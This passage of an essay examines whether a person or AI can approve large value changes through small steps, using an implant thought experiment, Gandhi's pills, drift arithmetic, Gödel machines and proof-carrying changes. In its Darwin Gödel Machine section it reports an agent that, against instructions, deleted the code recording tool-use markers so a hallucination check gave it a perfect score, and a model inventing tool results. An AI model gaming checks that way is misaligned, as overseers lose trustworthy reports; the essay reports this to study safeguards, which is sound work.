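If p is her credence that she would survive, accepting is worth 50 + 90p, which is more than 100 when p is above about 0.56. Doubts about her successor's judgement or aims would lower the 50, because her brother would get worse care, while doubts about her survival lower only p. A patient considering a dangerous heart operation has the same kind of doubt about survival, and nobody would call it distrust of the person who might wake up.

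Under the general definition of trust, Ada distrusts a successor who would not be her, because she would change the operation so that she survived it if she could. But she would be objecting to her own absence, not to anything her successor would do.

If Parfit is right, there is no hidden fact for p to be about. Ada should instead multiply the value of each future life by how strongly it is connected to her present one. If she stayed as she is, the strength would be, say, 0.8, because people change anyway. Staying is then worth (0.8 × 60) + 40 = 88. If d is the strength of the connection to her successor, accepting is worth 50 + 90d, which exceeds 88 when d is above about 0.42.

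On this view, doubts about survival and doubts about values partly overlap. Ada's love for her brother is part of what connects her to a later self, so an implant that destroyed it would lower both d and the value of her brother's care. But either doubt can arise without the other. A successor with total amnesia might look after him devotedly, and one who remembered their whole childhood might not care what happened to him. Ada could reasonably leave her brother with the first, even if she thought the second had a better claim to be her.

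## Approving a large change in small steps

Someone who would refuse to become a very different person might still agree to change slightly, and then slightly more. Suppose the surgeon can turn up the power of Ada's implant by one per cent a month. Each month, the current Ada decides only whether to approve a successor almost exactly like her, so no Ada ever has to approve a distant one. This proposal applies the present-self rule at every step and still permits large changes. Its weakness is that a slightly different self applies the rule each time.

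### Gandhi and the small pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) tests the idea on Gandhi, who refused the pill that would make him want to kill. He is now offered $1 million for each pill he takes that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. With 99% of his pacifism, he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he takes the first pill.

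Suppose each pill makes Gandhi 1% more murderous, and every version of him is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills. But after five pills he has only 95% of his original pacifism, and he is comfortable with falling to 90%. At 90% he is comfortable with 85%, and this continues until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

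Some invented numbers show how a hundred good decisions can add up to a disaster. Suppose each Gandhi values taking n more pills at n − n²/10, where n stands for the good the money would do and n²/10 for the harm he would cause. The original Gandhi then gives these values:

- Five pills: 5 − 2.5 = **2.5**, the highest value possible
- Ten pills: 10 − 10 = **0**
- A hundred pills: 100 − 1,000 = **−900**

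Each later Gandhi uses the same formula but starts counting from himself, so one more pill is always worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to him. If he considers one pill at a time, he always takes the next one. An original Gandhi who foresees this and cannot bind his later selves should refuse even the first pill. That seems a pity, since the first pill is nearly harmless and would pay for a lot of good.

Approval doesn't carry along the chain because it works like "lives near". Ann can live near Bob, and Bob near Carl, while Ann and Carl live far apart. "Is older than" works differently, because if Ann is older than Bob and Bob is older than Carl, Ann must be older than Carl.

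One can also calculate the drift for steps that each keep a fixed share of whatever values remain:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ **0.37**

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ **0.90**

An agent that keeps 99% of its values at each of 100 steps ends up with about 37% of them, and has lost half by step 69. If it keeps 99.9% each time, it ends up with about 90%. But smaller steps don't help if the agent takes proportionally more of them, since 1,000 steps that each keep 99.9% also leave about 37%.

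These figures apply when every step changes a value in the same direction, as Gandhi's pills do. If each step were as likely to strengthen the value as to weaken it, the changes would partly cancel, and the typical net change after 100 steps of 1% would be only about 10%.

### A billion changes

Now suppose Ada is software, a simulation of her brain detailed enough to think as she does. She wants to become far more intelligent without losing her values, so she plans a billion changes to her own code, most of them small. She examines each change carefully and makes it only if she thinks it is safe.

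If each change she approves has the same independent chance p of being disastrous, the chance that all of them are safe is (1 − p)^1,000,000,000:

| Chance that one approved change is disastrous | Chance that all billion are safe |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | practically zero |
| 1 in a billion | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% |

Some researchers who study the Löbian obstacle think that only formal proof could make her reliable enough. They expect that if she relies on ordinary careful reasoning, she will end up with very different values, stop working altogether, or realise how much confidence she needs and give up most of the billion changes. Testing could hardly give her that confidence, because she would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 100 billion.

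Critics reply that Ada can limit herself to changes that are easy to verify. For example, she can sort the possible states of a program into a limited number of kinds, list every move that could occur from one kind to another, and have a computer check that no sequence of moves leads to a bad kind. Programmers already use such methods on fairly complex software. She would have to forgo safe changes that she could not verify, but she might lose little by doing so. They also note that ordinary human reasoning doesn't seem to be limited by Löb's theorem, so there may be another way of reasoning that avoids the theorem and is still safe enough.

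Both sides accept proofs about particular changes but disagree about whether such proofs are enough for a long chain of changes. Version 999,999 of Ada will design version 1,000,000 on principles that the first Ada could not understand, so the first Ada can't check that design. She can only argue that it will be safe because every version builds only safe successors, and an agent that relies on proof runs into the Löbian obstacle when it tries to prove this.

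The arithmetic seems to show that careful judgement alone is not enough for a billion changes. It doesn't show that proof is enough, because a proof covers only the property Ada manages to state. If her statement of her values left out her brother, a billion flawless proofs would not protect him. Each change can also be less reliable if she makes fewer of them or can undo mistakes. For a 99% chance that a thousand changes are all safe, each can carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000. If she makes all billion but notices and reverses 999 of every 1,000 bad ones in time, each can carry a risk of about 1 in 100 million.

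### Fixed standards, stopping points and reversible steps

Gandhi could write down his original standard and require every later version of himself to apply it. He would then refuse the sixth pill, because it would leave him with 94% of his original pacifism and the standard is 95%. Small losses could no longer add up unnoticed, because each version would compare itself with the first Gandhi rather than the previous one. But a fixed standard also rules out any improvement that the first self would not recognise as one. The man who despises foreigners could never become tolerant, even in small steps, because his first self would have rejected the result.

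Scott Alexander recommends a stopping point set in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth. Enforcing this limit requires counting pills, not measuring his pacifism. The oath must bind him strongly, however, because at 95% pacifism he would prefer to break it and swear a new one at 90%.

It also helps to choose a line that people naturally treat as special, which game theorists call a Schelling point. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a man playing a computer game late at night who always prefers ten more minutes to stopping now. He does better if he resolves beforehand to stop at midnight, because he can then see any extra time as giving up the only line he was likely to keep.

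A stopping point rules out every improvement beyond it, including ones the first self would have wanted. If Ada swears to stop at 20% power and then learns that 21% would cure her migraines and change nothing else, she has to refuse or break her oath.

Ada could instead insist that every step be reversible. This is little use if the person who could reverse it no longer wants to, and a Gandhi with 37% of his pacifism would probably not ask for the rest back. The reversal would therefore have to be automatic. For example, the implant could switch off for a week every year, and Ada could decide without its influence whether to switch it on again. The doctors treating the man with Parkinson's disease did something similar when they turned off his stimulator before asking him to choose.

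Requiring each step to be reversible rules out improvements that work only if they are permanent. Under this rule, Ada could not let her brain grow around the implant, even if that would make it work much better. She would also be unable to unlearn everything she had learned with it.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an earlier kind of learning program that, at times it chose, checked which of its past changes had led to faster gains in reward and undid the others. The check covered everything up to the present, so the program could still undo a change that looked good at first if it led to bad ones. Unlike Gandhi, the program could judge its changes by a measure, reward, that did not depend on its current preferences.

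### Gradual enhancement and the example of love

Blackford recommends a gradual path to radical enhancement, which would allow "successive stocktakes, decision points, and iterations". Blackford thinks that individuals and governments may be able to justify only cautious first steps at any given time. Once the next choices are clear enough to describe, philosophers and scientists can argue about specific proposals.

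This argument is strong on evidence. If thousands of people were living with the implant at 10% power, Ada could see how they were doing before she went to 20%, and she would never have to be the first person to make a huge leap. The argument is weaker on drift, because the people who carry out each stocktake will already have changed. They would need to ask how far they had come since the beginning, as well as whether the last step went well. Blackford is less troubled by this because people's present values already include some openness to new ones.

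Love raises a different problem for decision points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does having coffee with them or dinner after that. Yet someone looking back on a relationship of several decades may find that it has changed their preferences, plans and whole approach to life in ways they could not have imagined. A person who approves each step separately never faces the question of whether to be transformed. If they take stock after twenty years, they will already be in love when they judge the relationship.

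But few people would think this a good reason to refuse the coffee. A rule against every transformation that nobody approved as a whole would also rule out many happy marriages. Small steps are most worrying when the first self would reject the destination. The original Gandhi can describe where the pills lead and already rejects it, whereas someone who smiles at an acquaintance has no such objection to a long marriage. When Ada can't tell where the steps lead, taking them slowly gives her more chances to find out, though the standards she judges it by may have changed by then.

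### A machine that changes only on proof

The Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program that Schmidhuber proposed, avoids Gandhi's mistake by judging the whole chain at the first step. It starts with a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

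**The utility of making this rewrite now is higher than the utility of leaving the code as it is.**

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proposed rewrite therefore has to beat every later rewrite that the machine would give up by adopting it now. The utility of the proposed rewrite also includes the effects of every change that later versions will make. A Gandhi who worked like this would count the sixth to the hundredth pills against the first one. He might look for a single rewrite that made him take five pills and then refuse the rest.

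The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. In effect, the first version's standard applies to every later change, with the advantages and disadvantages of any fixed standard.

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove to be one, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than complete ones. Suppose a machine controls a robot that needs food, the fridge is empty at 8 pm, and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that changing its plans and leaving now is better than staying at home.

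A small change to the code can still be hard to justify. Fallenstein and Soares expect advanced AI systems to modify themselves regularly while leaving most of their design intact most of the time. When they tried to show that an agent could justify such minor changes, they ran into the Löbian obstacle. Schmidhuber's guarantee that each rewrite is the best available assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent.

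### A machine that changes on test results

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace proof with testing because they think it is impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The language model stays fixed, but the agent can rewrite the code around it, including its tools and its way of working.

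The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent goes through the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents try another 140.
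5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best one.

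The improvements seem to carry over to a different test and a newer language model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the first agent scored 19.0% with the same model.

The archive can keep an agent that scores worse than its parent. This happened twice in the best agent's ancestry, and both times the descendants went on to do better. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended this lineage at the first drop in score. In a comparison run that kept only the latest working agent, a bad change made later progress harder because there was no earlier agent to return to.

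A separate experiment showed how a test can go wrong. The language model sometimes wrote as if it had run a tool and invented the results. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop this. To detect invented tool use, they had the agent's code record markers whenever it used a tool, then checked whether the model's text contained those markers. The highest possible score was 2.

One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting claims about tools that had not run. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its ancestry. Despite instructions to leave the markers alone, it had removed the code that recorded them, so the check found nothing even though the model could still invent results. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible.

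Small steps gave no protection here, since two were enough. By score alone, the system would have ranked the agent that had disabled the check above the one that had partly solved the problem. The archive preserved every change, so the researchers could see what had happened and could have gone back to an earlier agent. These safeguards are real, but they depend on people reading the changes.

### Changes that carry proofs

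Amin's systems, which accept a change only with a checked proof, lie between these two machines. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody has to trust it. Language models make this approach more practical, because they can write both the change and the proof.

Amin's tower of interpreters requires each change to preserve everything that already worked. Unlike approval, preservation carries over from one step to the next. If the second version preserves what the first did, and the third preserves what the second did, the third also preserves what the first did. Everything that worked at the start will therefore still work the same way after a million changes.

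The same property prevents some improvements. If the first version of the water program opened the wrong valve in a certain kind of storm, a rule that preserved all its existing behaviour would preserve that mistake too. Fixing the mistake would require changing the rule. In Amin's design, each level's rule for accepting changes can itself be changed, but only with the approval of the level above. This makes the system more flexible, but anyone who relies on it then needs to know which changes the higher levels will approve.

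### The judge behind an outside test

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent proposes a change, which is judged by its score on a benchmark that people chose, not by the parent or the successor. The agents cannot alter the benchmark or the rules for choosing parents, so the standard stays the same while they change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could also revise the rules for choosing parents. They separately raise the idea of an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

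Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that current systems depend on outside tests because they can't examine themselves well enough. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. They conjecture a similar threshold for self-improvement. To keep improving without human help, a system would need a usable description of itself and the ability to simulate its own operation, evaluate the result and modify itself accordingly.

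One paper proves that a program can simulate its own code for a limited number of steps, and that such a program can form the core of a self-improving system. The paper finds only fragments of this ability in current language models, which often stop improving after a few rounds of self-correction. The Darwin Gödel Machine also falls short, because its agents rewrite the code around a language model that they can't change.

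Crossing the threshold would not settle who should judge. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's program includes a function that evaluates its simulated behaviour, and they acknowledge that whether the program improves depends partly on that function. If the function rewards the wrong thing, better self-knowledge will help the program pursue it. A limited simulation can also miss harm that appears only later.

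Some newer designs also change how agents are judged. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's line of descendants will do, which is closer to Schmidhuber's original idea than scoring each agent by itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve together with the agents, in separate periods so that the standard doesn't shift too quickly. Evolving the evaluators could keep the tests from becoming too easy, but it also brings back Gandhi's problem, since each new evaluator could be slightly more lenient than the last.

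Ada could also use an outside test. The surgeon's clinic might raise the implant's power each month only if she passed a test of memory and reasoning. She could pass every time while gradually losing interest in her brother, because the test would not cover him. She could ask the clinic to add questions about him, but she would have to ask before the first increase, while she still cared about the answers.
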